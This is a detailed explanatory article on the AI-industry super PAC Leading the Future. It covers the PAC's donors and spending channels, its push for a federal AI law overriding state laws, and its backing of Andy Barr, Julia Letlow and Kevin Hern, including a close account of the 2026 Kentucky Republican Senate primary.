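# Leading the Future's backing of Andy Barr, Julia Letlow and Kevin Hern in the 2026 Senate elections

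## Leading the Future and what it wanted from Congress

Leading the Future is a US super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Investors and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry launched it in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour their AI policies. The group's main aim was a federal AI law that would override state laws. In May 2026 it endorsed three Republican members of the House of Representatives who were running for the Senate: Andy Barr of Kentucky, Julia Letlow of Louisiana and Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. All three won their nominations and then, on 3 November 2026, their seats, in a year when Democrats took both houses of Congress. It is hard to tell whether the group's money helped them win, partly because the sums it announced differ considerably from those it reported.

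### Founders and donors

Leading the Future registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law, on 15 August 2025. Its backers announced it ten days later with $100 million in funding. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) listed the backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; the investor Ron Conway; Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir; and Perplexity, an AI search company.

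Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, both political consultants, run the group. Moffatt comes from Republican campaigns. Vlasto worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and was later a spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who wanted regulation the industry opposed, and rewarding allies in both parties.

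Four people supplied $75 million of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future's lead committee took in, so its funding is narrower than its list of backers suggests. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from Perplexity. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the following quarter lists only one donation, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Both filings attribute the firm's donations equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI itself is not among the donors, although headlines often call the group "OpenAI-linked".

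### How a donation becomes an advertisement

A super PAC may accept donations of any size from people and companies, and may spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates. But it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with a campaign. This kind of outside spending has grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) recounts this history in arguing for an end to unlimited election spending.

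Such a group can support a candidate through an endorsement, a pledge or an independent expenditure, but only the last leaves a federal record of money spent on a race. An endorsement is a public statement and can cost nothing. A pledge is a sum the group announces in advance. Fox News reported in May 2026 that Leading the Future was pledging $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, but the announcement did not oblige the group to spend that amount. An independent expenditure is a payment, made without coordination, for a message that expressly urges a vote for or against a named federal candidate. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, groups must report these payments within 48 hours for spending of $10,000 or more, and within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election.

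Leading the Future usually pays for advertisements through two other super PACs: American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. By the end of June each had received $20 million. On 4 June 2026 Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* still showed no independent expenditures by Leading the Future itself. Press reports that it "spent" money on Barr, Letlow or Hern in practice refer to spending by American Mission. In mid-October a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who support data centres.

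The money passes through one more company before it reaches a television station. In a complaint to the FEC, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) found that American Mission had paid about 94% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, and Think Big about 97% of its own to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The complaint alleges that they exist to hide the firms that do the work, which would break disclosure law, but the evidence is circumstantial. The sums kept growing, and by late October more than $30 million had gone through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. The filings give the candidate,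 the date and the amount, but not the firm that made or placed the advertisement.

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, is even harder to track. It promotes the economic benefits of AI and argues for national rules, and according to reporting that the complaint cites, it has paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American industry. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit may run "issue ads" that name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total, and it never has to name its donors. Leading the Future reported giving Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025. There is no public record of what else the nonprofit received or from whom, so any total for the network's spending on a race is a minimum.

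### How much money the network had

The amounts Leading the Future announced, as reported by NOTUS and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), are much larger than those in its FEC filings. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) totaled the super PACs' filings for 2025, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) covered the second quarter of 2026.

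| Date | Announced for the whole network | Filed with the FEC |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | More than $125m raised, more than $70m in hand | $50.8m raised, $49.6m in hand (all super PACs) |
| End of March 2026 | More than $140m raised to date | Another $25m raised, $51.1m in hand (lead committee) |
| End of June 2026 | No new total | $31.5m in hand (lead committee), after $20m in transfers |
| Late October 2026 | No new total | $34m in hand (network) |

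The gap for 2025 is about $74 million. Gifts to Build American AI could explain some of it, but the figures suggest that unpaid commitments from donors explain a good part. If all $125 million had arrived in cash and $70 million was left, the network had already spent about $55 million. The super PACs reported spending little more than $1 million of that, so Build American AI would have had to spend nearly all the rest within a few months. The April announcement also suggests that the $125 million included commitments. Adding the new $25 million would give $150 million, but the group announced "more than $140 million", which makes sense if it had already counted part of the new gift as a commitment. The safest reading, though an inference, is that $50.8 million was the cash on record and the $125 million probably included commitments.

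Campaign Legal Center's complaint also gives a figure of over $125 million, seemingly because it counts $50 million twice. It lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, although the filings show these as the same money. Without the duplication, its list totals $75.1 million.

The latest total has a similar problem. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network, showed $80.8 million raised by early December 2026, including $5.5 million for Think Big, of which $5 million had come from Leading the Future itself. Donations from outside the network were about $75.9 million, and the tracker shows no new gift to the lead committee after February 2026. The network had made $37.6 million of independent expenditures in 50 races, half of it supporting Republicans and none opposing them. In May, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC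 doubles down in Kentucky* had reported a plan to spend $140 million on the midterms. The recorded spending is just over a quarter of that, though Build American AI's undisclosed spending may explain part of the difference.

### A federal law in place of state laws

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass what it calls a "national framework", a law that would set one AI standard for the whole country and override state AI laws. NOTUS describes the phrase as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

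Before Leading the Future existed, Congress rejected a blunter version of what the group wanted, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill at the end of the year and failed. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress can, and in May 2026 the administration was still pressing for a single federal framework. Fox News reported that month that Trump had also postponed an order that would have increased federal oversight of the industry, after apparent objections from AI leaders.

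The group bases its case on growth and competition with China. It argues that differing state rules would slow American developers and give Chinese ones an advantage. In Axios' *Scoop*, Vlasto said the candidates it supports would pass a "strong and smart" national framework that creates jobs, wins the race against China and protects children, users and communities. Moffatt and Vlasto have also argued that AI leadership will shape national security, and that lawmakers should not let "demagoguery" distract them from it.

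Opponents doubt that a strong federal standard would follow once the state laws were gone. In April 2026 several advocacy organisations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* goes further and accuses the donors of seeking to ban all state AI laws and to win legal immunity if their systems kill people. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats, signed the campaign's pledge to reject the money. Campaign Legal Center is concerned instead that a handful of donors can drown out everyone else in a debate over regulating the donors' own industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area.

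A federal law that set firm duties for developers would answer some of these objections, while one that mainly removed state rules would confirm them. In their statements to the press, Moffatt and Vlasto named goals but no specific duties. Three Democrats the group endorsed in the spring, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, had all called for AI to be regulated, which does not fit the charge that it wants no regulation. But its largest single target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him in a Democratic primary for the House, which he lost in June.

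### Public First Action

Public First Action is the main source of money opposing Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the nonprofit in 2025 for that purpose. It supports transparency rules for AI developers and opposes the preemption of state laws. Its structure resembles Leading the Future's, with a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both parties.

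Money from the AI industry also funds this side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, has given Public First Action at least $20 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave it on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million in total. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent heavily in support of Bores. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom the public cannot identify.

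Leading the Future reported far more money in the bank, but the two sides were closer in spending. Sledge puts their combined spending in the 2026 primaries at $50.7 million, of which about $27 million came from Leading the Future's network and $23 million from Public First's. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

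### Why safe Republican Senate seats mattered

A national framework has to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed how far the industry was from 60. A new senator is also a longer-lasting ally than a new House member, because Senate terms last six years and House terms last two.

None of the three seats had an elected incumbent running in the general election. Mitch McConnell was retiring in Kentucky, Markwayne Mullin had left his Oklahoma seat to become Secretary of Homeland Security, and Bill Cassidy had lost the Republican primary in Louisiana. In states that reliably elect Republicans, the party's nominee usually wins the seat. Advertising can make more difference in a primary than in November because fewer people vote and they can't use party labels to choose between the candidates. Fox News made this point about three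 safe House districts where the group was active, writing that outside money "could prove decisive" in the primaries.

That reasoning is weaker when the candidate is ahead. In May Fox News described Letlow and Hern as frontrunners with Trump's backing, and by then Barr had won his primary. Money spent on a likely winner does less to change the result, but it can earn goodwill with a future senator and add to the group's record of victories. Moffatt's account of the strategy is consistent with both motives, since he spoke of looking for places where the group's resources could "help cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress".

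## The Kentucky Republican primary, 2025 to 19 May 2026

In August 2025, the month Leading the Future registered with the FEC, two polls put Barr 20 points or more behind Daniel Cameron, a former state attorney general. Nine months later Barr won the primary, beating Cameron by almost 30 points. In between, a few billionaires and several anonymous nonprofits paid for a long advertising war, mostly between Barr and a third candidate, the businessman Nate Morris. President Trump endorsed Barr 18 days before the vote. Leading the Future joined late and supplied a small part of the money.

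### Cameron's early lead

McConnell announced early in 2025 that he would not run again, and Cameron entered the race that February. Cameron had won statewide office in 2019. In 2023 he was the party's nominee for governor, with Trump's endorsement, but lost to the Democrat Andy Beshear. Barr had represented the area around Lexington in the House since 2013. Morris, a former chief executive of Rubicon Technologies, ran as an outsider and launched his campaign on Donald Trump Jr.'s podcast in June 2025.

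Cameron led the polls but raised little. At the end of September 2025 his campaign had $629,748 in the bank, while Barr's had $6.6 million. Cameron's campaign had by then bought no television advertising. Morris had just lent his own campaign $3 million. WKMS's *Kentucky candidates already raising and spending large sums in US Senate race* reported that both Barr's and Cameron's private polls had Cameron near 40%, Barr in the mid-20s and Morris at almost 10%. Outside groups were already attacking Barr and Morris on television, but not Cameron.

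| Poll | Barr | Cameron | Morris | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin & Associates, April 2025 | 18% | 44% | 2% | 36% |
| UpONE Insights, October 2025 | 25% | 42% | 10% | 23% |
| Emerson College, 31 January to 2 February 2026 | 24% | 21% | 14% | 37% |
| UpONE Insights, February 2026 | 29% | 33% | 12% | 26% |
| UpONE Insights, March 2026 | 26% | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| Public Opinion Strategies, 10 to 12 March 2026 | 29% | 31% | 13% | 27% |
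| Emerson College, 29 to 31 March 2026 | 28% | 21% | 15% | 29% |
| UpONE Insights, April 2026 | 33% | 32% | 13% | 17% |
| Public Opinion Strategies, 3 to 5 May 2026 | 43% | 24% | 9% | 19% |
| UpONE Insights, 9 to 11 May 2026 | 46% | 27% | 8% | 16% |

Emerson is the only pollster in the table that is not a Republican firm. All the firms had Morris in third place, but they disagreed widely about Barr and Cameron. In March, UpONE had Cameron 16 points ahead, while Emerson had Barr 7 points ahead. Comparing polls by the same firm is therefore safer than reading the table as one continuous trend.

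### Who paid for the advertising

By the end of March 2026, the three campaigns and the super PACs aligned with them had spent about $48 million, according to WVXU's *Billionaires, dark money bankroll much of $48M spent*. About $28 million of the spending in the race went to television advertising. The table below lists the main outside groups. The sums cover different periods, and one is for money raised, so they cannot be added together.

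| Group | Side | Known sources of money | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for Kentucky | For Morris | Elon Musk, $10m; Thomas Klingenstein, $2.5m | More than $14m spent, January to March 2026 |
| Win It Back | Against Barr | Jeff Yass | $5.4m spent by the end of March |
| Restoration of America | For Morris | Richard Uihlein | More than $1m spent in 2025 |
| Keep America Great | For Barr, against Morris | Three nonprofits, $10.64m; Crypto.com, $2.3m | More than $16m raised by the end of June |
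| KY PAC | Against Cameron | Probably one nonprofit | $980,000 spent in early April |
| Defend American Jobs and Fellowship PAC | $7.8m for Barr, $0.2m for Morris | Cryptocurrency industry | $8m spent |
| American Mission | For Barr | Leading the Future | $676,368 spent |
| Protect and Serve | For Cameron | Not reported | $200,000 spent in early April |

Morris's backers were a few publicly known donors. Yass, a Pennsylvania financier, supplied all of Win It Back's money. The group is the super PAC of the Club for Growth, a conservative organisation that spends heavily in Republican primaries. Klingenstein manages a hedge fund and chairs a pro-Trump think tank. Uihlein, who owns a shipping supplies company, had backed Cameron three years earlier, when Restoration of America funded more than $2 million of advertisements for Cameron's campaign for governor. Morris had also lent his own campaign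 almost $5 million by the end of March.

Keep America Great, Barr's largest outside supporter, got most of its money from donors nobody can identify. Its first donors were ordinary political ones, including a national PAC of anaesthesiologists, a property developer and the owners of a horse farm, and it had raised only $700,000 by June 2025. Most of the later money came through nonprofits and was what critics call "dark money". The watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington traced it in *dark money network spending more than ever in 2026 cycle*. The nonprofits behind Keep America Great belong to a group of thirteen that share an accountant and typically have no employees, a single board member and a rented mailbox for an address.

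CREW found that five nonprofits in this network put more than $14.5 million into the Kentucky race, more than the network had put into any other election in the cycle. They gave $10.64 million to Keep America Great and $3.85 million to a super PAC that attacked Cameron, almost certainly KY PAC. Another $81,000 went to a group supporting Cameron. Because the original donors are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether AI investors were among them. Only the $676,368 from American Mission can be traced to the AI industry, and the true figure could be higher.

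The cryptocurrency industry spent more than ten times as much on Barr as Leading the Future's network did. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists $7.17 million in the Kentucky race from Defend American Jobs, the Republican arm of Fairshake, the group on which Leading the Future was modelled. It lists another $850,000 from Fellowship PAC, also a crypto group. Much of this spending probably came after March, because WVXU's April report put all positive television advertising for Barr to that point at less than $4 million. Outside help for Barr therefore probably surged in the last weeks of the primary, at the same time as Trump's endorsement.

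### Immigration, McConnell and loyalty to Trump

The advertisements were mainly about which candidate was closest to Trump. Morris attacked both of his rivals over their ties to McConnell, who had supported most of Trump's policies but sometimes broke with him. Cameron had once been McConnell's general counsel. At the Fancy Farm Picnic, a yearly event known for fiery speeches, Morris called Barr and Cameron "McConnell boys", and Barr called Morris's campaign a "dumpster fire". Win It Back put $2 million into a television campaign on the same theme. Its narrator said McConnell had "groomed" Barr as an intern, according to Club for Growth's *WIB PAC Blitzes Barr with $2M Ad Buy*.

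In March 2026 the contest turned to immigration. Morris wanted to halt all legal immigration, and his allies portrayed Barr as too soft on the issue. Win It Back spent nearly $750,000 in less than a week on an advertisement called "Amnesty Andy", according to Axios' *GOP fight to replace McConnell turns ugly over immigration* (2026). Barr replied that he had never supported amnesty and that the group was attacking him for voting for Trump's own border plans. His lawyer then wrote to every broadcast and cable station in the state, threatening legal action unless they dropped an immigration advertisement by a pro-Morris group, according to Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart ‘patently false’ Kentucky Senate ad* (2026).

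Barr's side also used immigration against Morris. Keep America Great had started in 2025 by calling him a "fake" conservative and a "woke liberal". According to Everett's *Republican spending rises in Kentucky Senate race* (2026), it paid $750,000 in March for an advertisement on his company's immigration record, bringing its spending in the race to $7.5 million. Barr's own campaign praised immigration agents and criticised diversity programmes. Its advertisement that drew the most attention showed Barr saying "it's not a sin to be white".

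None of the three had Trump's endorsement at this point, so they used smaller signs of his favour. Trump spoke in northern Kentucky in March and called Barr a "good guy and a warrior". Within days Barr was using the remark in a television advertisement. Andy Barr for Senate's *New Barr Ad Features President Trump Praising Him* (2026) announced the advertisement and also mentioned that Barr had chaired Trump's 2024 primary campaign in the state. WVXU's and Axios' accounts of the advertising do not mention AI policy.

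### Elon Musk's $10 million

Musk gave Fight for Kentucky $10 million in January 2026, about 70% of what the group raised in the first quarter. It was his largest gift ever in a Senate race. He had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024, then fell out with him over the cost of Trump's tax and spending bill and suggested forming a third party. They had largely made up by the end of 2025, and Musk was again giving money to Republicans.

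Musk also owns xAI, an AI company that competes with OpenAI. He backed Morris and Leading the Future's donors backed Barr, so people who had made money from AI were funding both sides of the primary. There is no evidence that AI policy had anything to do with Musk's gift, so this split does not show that AI companies were fighting over federal law.

Morris, who had spoken with Musk shortly before, gave the fullest explanation. When Steinhauser (2026), in *Elon Musk pours a staggering $10M into Kentucky Senate race*, asked him why he thought Musk had chosen him, Morris mentioned his business background, his willingness to take on "the Mitch McConnell machine", his experience of creating jobs and his hard line on immigration. He did not mention AI. The Washington Examiner's *Musk donates $10 million to pro-Trump Kentucky Senate candidate* similarly reported that Morris's pro-business and anti-establishment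 message won Musk over. Musk is also close to Vice President JD Vance, a friend of Morris.

These accounts are not conclusive, because Morris had good reason to describe the gift in terms that would appeal to Republican voters, and the two men could have discussed AI privately without saying so. But Fight for Kentucky's use of the money fits Morris's explanation. Its advertisements presented Morris as Trump's ally and Barr as weak on immigration. A halt to all legal immigration would also be an odd cause for an AI company to fund, because the industry recruits many of its researchers from abroad. The gift was most likely a personal political one, unrelated to the donor's ownership of an AI company.

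Musk's candidate was out of the race before the votes were counted, but Musk continued to support the party and by July was planning a large effort for Republicans in the midterms, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026).

### Money and support by the end of March

WVXU calculated that 57% of the $48 million, about $27 million, had gone to help Morris and less than 3%, about $1.3 million, to help Cameron. Roughly $19 million had gone to help Barr. Morris had the most money behind him but was third in Emerson's poll of 29–31 March, with 15% to Barr's 28% and Cameron's 21%.

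The comparison does show that money alone could not put a candidate in front, and that Cameron could stay competitive without it. He had not aired any television advertisements, but he had already run statewide twice, and while he was not advertising, his opponents had reason to spend their money against each other instead of him.

Morris's low poll numbers do not show that the advertising failed. He was at 2% in the spring of 2025, before he entered the race, so much of his 15% may have come from advertising that made him known. Nearly half of the television money also paid for attacks on Barr or Morris. A successful attack lowers the target's support without necessarily raising support for the sponsor's candidate, and Barr might have been well above 28% if Win It Back and Fight for Kentucky had stayed out of the race. Morris's side may also have spent so much because his poll numbers were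 low.

Emerson's two polls give a slightly better test, because the same pollster asked about the same candidates two months apart. Morris's support barely moved, from 14% to 15%, although Fight for Kentucky spent more than $14 million in the first three months of the year, most of it from Musk. Barr rose from 24% to 28%, and Cameron stayed at 21%. All these changes are within the polls' margins of error of about 4 points, so they could hide a small gain for Morris. Keep America Great was also attacking Morris at the same time, and the two campaigns may have offset each other. In January, Barr's campaign manager, Blake Gober, had predicted that more spending by Morris would only "cement" a two-man race between Barr and Cameron, which was roughly the state of the race by the end of March.

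In early April, KY PAC broke the truce with Cameron and spent $980,000 on advertisements against him. Protect and Serve, a pro-police group, responded by spending $200,000 in his favour. UpONE's next poll had Cameron at 32%, down from 42% in March, and Barr narrowly ahead. The April figure may be partly noise rather than an effect of the advertisements, because the same firm had found Cameron at 33% in February, when nobody was running a large campaign against him.

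### Trump's endorsement and the result

On the evening of 1 May, Trump settled the contest between Barr and Morris with two posts on Truth Social. AP (2026) reported that in the first he asked Morris to "step aside" and join the administration in an ambassadorship he would name later. In the second he endorsed Barr. Morris left the race and endorsed Barr the same evening, after their allies had spent months and millions of dollars attacking each other.

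*Trump causes political earthquake in KY* (Horsley, 2026) noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier in the week of the endorsement that Trump was considering Barr. Trump's stated reason was that Barr was the only candidate who would "easily defeat the Democrat" in November. Cameron had lost with Trump's endorsement in 2023, which may have counted against him. *Trump endorses Barr in Republican primary for U.S. Senate in Kentucky* (Tate, 2026) reported that Barr had also backed Ed Gallrein, Trump's choice to unseat the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in another Kentucky primary. Cameron's consultant, Brandon Moody, offered another explanation for the endorsement: "Congrats to Mitch McConnell for getting his guy."

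Barr's support rose in the polls that followed. UpONE had him at 33% in April and 46% on 9 to 11 May. Public Opinion Strategies had him at 29% in mid-March and 43% on 3 to 5 May, days after the endorsement. Cameron fell 5 points in the UpONE polls and 7 in the Public Opinion Strategies polls. Both firms still listed Morris, who kept 8% or 9%, so some of Barr's gain of 13 or 14 points must have come from undecided voters or Cameron's supporters, not just from Morris's.

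News reports after the primary treated the endorsement as a key factor in Barr's victory. CREW accepted that it had helped a great deal but argued that the anonymous money deserved attention too. Their effects are hard to separate because Morris's withdrawal, the attacks on Cameron and much of the crypto groups' spending all came within a few weeks. Still, the timing suggests the endorsement was the main cause. Barr and his allies had spent about $19 million by the end of March, yet he was still below 30% in both March polls by Republican firms and in Emerson's. No earlier round of advertising had raised his support nearly as much.

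On 19 May Barr won the primary with 283,833 votes (60.5%) to Cameron's 144,592 (30.8%). Nine minor candidates shared the rest. Compared with UpONE's last poll, Barr gained more than 14 points and Cameron fewer than 4, so most late deciders seem to have gone to Barr. He would face the Democrat Charles Booker in November.

### When Leading the Future entered

Leading the Future began supporting Barr before he won the nomination and before it published its list of Senate endorsements. Axios reported on 22 May that the group had pledged $750,000 for him and that the spending had started during the primary.

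American Mission almost certainly began spending in support of Barr between the beginning of April and 8 May. In the second half of March, Transformer recorded the group spending about $687,000 on Clay Fuller, a House candidate in Georgia, and nothing in Kentucky. WVXU's account of the money up to the end of March does not mention the group either. By 8 May, Transformer had recorded $181,282 of spending in support of Barr.

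Trump endorsed Barr a week before the end of that period, and neither tracker gives the day of the first payment. Leading the Future may therefore have chosen Barr in April, when he and Cameron were close in the polls, or only after Trump's endorsement had made him the favourite. Choosing him in April would have been a gamble, while choosing him after the endorsement would fit the group's habit of backing candidates who were already likely to win.

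Most of the money came after Trump endorsed Barr. Citation Needed lists $676,368 from American Mission for Barr in the primary, of which no more than $181,282 can have come before 1 May. At least $495,000 therefore came later, when Barr had Trump's support, Morris had left the race and a poll had already put Barr 19 points ahead of Cameron.

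## The May 2026 endorsements and the candidates' records on AI

On 22 May 2026, three days after Barr won the Kentucky primary, Leading the Future endorsed ten Republican members of the House. Three of them, Barr, Letlow and Hern, were running for the Senate. The group had published a first list of twelve names in April. The May list also included Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, who had openly looked for ways to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. None of the three Senate candidates was known for work on that question, but all had Trump's support and were likely to win.

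### Three contests at different stages

Barr was already the nominee, so the endorsement could help him only in the November general election, in a state where Trump won 64% of the vote in 2024, according to WTOP (2026). Letlow and Hern still had to win their nominations. Letlow was in a runoff against John Fleming, the state treasurer, after the first round eliminated Senator Bill Cassidy. Hern's primary was more than three weeks away.

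Leading the Future also announced money for Kurt Alme, a former US attorney running for the Senate in Montana. He was not on the list because he was not a member of the House.

| Candidate | Position on 22 May | Next vote | Trump's endorsement | Money announced in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Barr, Kentucky | Nominee | 3 November | 1 May | $750,000 |
| Julia Letlow, Louisiana | In a runoff | 27 June | By early May | Part of $2m |
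| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma | Frontrunner in the primary | 16 June | By late May | Part of $2m |
| Kurt Alme, Montana | Candidate in the primary | 2 June | By late May | Part of $2m |

When the group announced the $2 million, Zac Moffatt said it wanted leaders in Congress who understood AI's economic benefits and the importance of "establishing a clear national framework" (Fox News, 2026). He called building that coalition now "critical to our mission". In the Fox report, he did not mention any bill, vote or speech by Letlow, Hern or Alme.

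The group spoke differently about Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose House primary it was also spending money to influence. It said it was supporting "proven legislative champions" who had already shown leadership on AI. Moffatt described the wider effort as cultivating a "deep bench", which could include people with little record on AI.

Support for a national framework is also a weak indicator of a candidate's position on AI regulation. In February, the rival group Public First Action advertised in support of two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. One would write Trump's call for a national framework into law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Both sides could therefore support a national framework while disagreeing about what it should require and which state laws it should override.

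### What the group promised to spend

The $750,000 pledge for Barr that Axios reported on 22 May covered both the primary and the general election, but most of it had probably been spent by then. American Mission spent $676,368 in the primary, which would leave about $74,000 for the campaign against Booker.

Some reports made the pledge to Barr look far larger than it was. On 23 May, Miller (2026) wrote in *Super PAC Invests Heavily to Support Pro-AI Candidates* that the group was bolstering its efforts in Kentucky's Senate race "with $125 million in funding". Leading the Future said it had raised that amount for its work nationwide, and the pledge to Barr was 0.6% of the total.

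The group announced the $2 million for Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma separately, giving the announcement first to Fox News. It said it would spend $1.5 million of this immediately. The announcement can be dated to between 17 and 26 May, because Fox News wrote that Cassidy had lost the 16 May Louisiana vote "last week", and a second article by Miller repeated the pledge on 26 May.

The $2 million was a combined figure for the three candidates, and Fox News did not report how it would be divided among the states. An equal split would have meant about $667,000 for each candidate, but the announcement did not commit the group to one, so it could have spent most of the money on a single race.

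The same announcement included $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington state, separate from the $750,000 for Barr. The group said it would pay for television, streaming, direct mail and text messages so that its candidates were "defined early". The spending came late for Letlow, because Louisiana Republicans had already voted once and the runoff was about five weeks away.

### Barr's bills on power for AI

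Barr has the clearest record on AI of the three, and it is mostly about electricity. The main item is the *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act* (2025), a bill he introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 November 2025. It would amend the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to speed up construction of data centres and the power plants that serve them.

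The bill covers data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts and mainly train, develop or run AI models. It also covers power plants of at least 100 megawatts that are under contract to supply those data centres and can run for at least 85% of the hours in a typical year. Plants that depend mainly on wind or sun don't qualify, even with batteries. Transmission lines, gas pipelines, coal mines and the railways that carry the fuel would also count as "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure".

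The president could designate any such project as a national defence priority. Federal agencies would then have to review it simultaneously, and one agency would lead the environmental reviews. They would have to finish within two years of a complete application unless the president found extraordinary circumstances. Opponents would have 60 days to sue, and a court could cancel an approval only on clear and convincing evidence that it was unlawful. The president could also exempt a project from new federal emissions limits if national defence required it.

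Under the bill, federal loans and other assistance could cover up to 90% of the cost of a power plant serving a designated project, and coal plants are explicitly eligible. If a later federal law or rule stopped or seriously impaired a designated facility's operation for 180 days or more, the government would have to pay the owner for the lost value and revenue. Under that clause, a future federal limit on training large AI models could require the government to compensate data centre owners, although the courts would have to decide whether such a limit impaired a facility's "operation".

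The bill would benefit companies that build and use large data centres, including some that back Leading the Future, but it has no provision overriding state AI laws. Its deadlines apply to federal permits, and its compensation clause excludes losses caused by state or local governments. A member of Congress could support the whole bill and still want states to regulate chatbots or deepfakes.

The bill also seems meant to help Kentucky's coal industry as much as AI. In *Barr in HFAC* (2026), Andy Barr's office posted a video of him at the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January, titled "Kentucky Coal can Boost U.S. in AI Race". The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the day the bill was introduced.

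An earlier bill, which Barr announced in September 2025 with Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had more bipartisan support. It would speed up permits for interstate power lines. The Energy Department currently designates broad corridors for new lines, but Barr's office said this had not produced a single transmission project. The bill would end the corridors and let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approve individual lines. States would still have at least a year to decide on a line before its developer could apply to the commission, and only customers who benefited from the line would pay for it.

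Barr presented the power-line bill as a way to stay "ahead of China in the race for AI" and said data centres could not run without reliable, affordable power. Leading the Future also bases its case for preempting state AI laws on competition with China, whereas Barr was arguing against slow permits for power lines.

His other technology bills reflect the same concern about China. AIP's *Andy Barr*, a profile of his legislation, lists the FIGHT China Act of March 2025, whose full title refers to "guardrails" on foreign investment, and a bill from that September on protecting American research and talent. Not every candidate who was tough on China was on Leading the Future's side. One of Public First's super PACs was advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted to limit foreign adversaries' access to AI chips.

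### Letlow and Hern

Letlow's known record on AI before the endorsement is largely her support for one data centre. In late 2024, Meta announced that it would spend $10 billion on its largest AI data centre, in Richland Parish, in Letlow's district. Mckendry reported in *Landry, state leaders reveal plans for $10B Meta data center* that the company expected more than 5,000 construction jobs and 500 permanent ones. Meta also promised over $200 million for local roads and water systems. Letlow called the announcement "a day that transforms Louisiana".

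Almost any member of Congress would welcome an investment of that size at home. Cassidy, whom Letlow later defeated, also praised the project, crediting "strategic planning" and "dedicated leadership". Letlow's support for the data centre therefore gave Leading the Future little reason to prefer her to Cassidy, and it does not show her views on safety rules for AI models or on preemption.

On 13 July, Julia Letlow's office welcomed a $50 billion expansion of Meta's data centre site and stressed that Meta would cover the energy and water costs so that other customers did not (*Letlow Statement on Meta Expansion in Northeast Louisiana*, 2026). The statement shows that Letlow was aware of the main local objection to data centres, but it came seven weeks after the endorsement, so it can't help explain why she was endorsed. It is unclear whether Letlow had sponsored any AI legislation by then.

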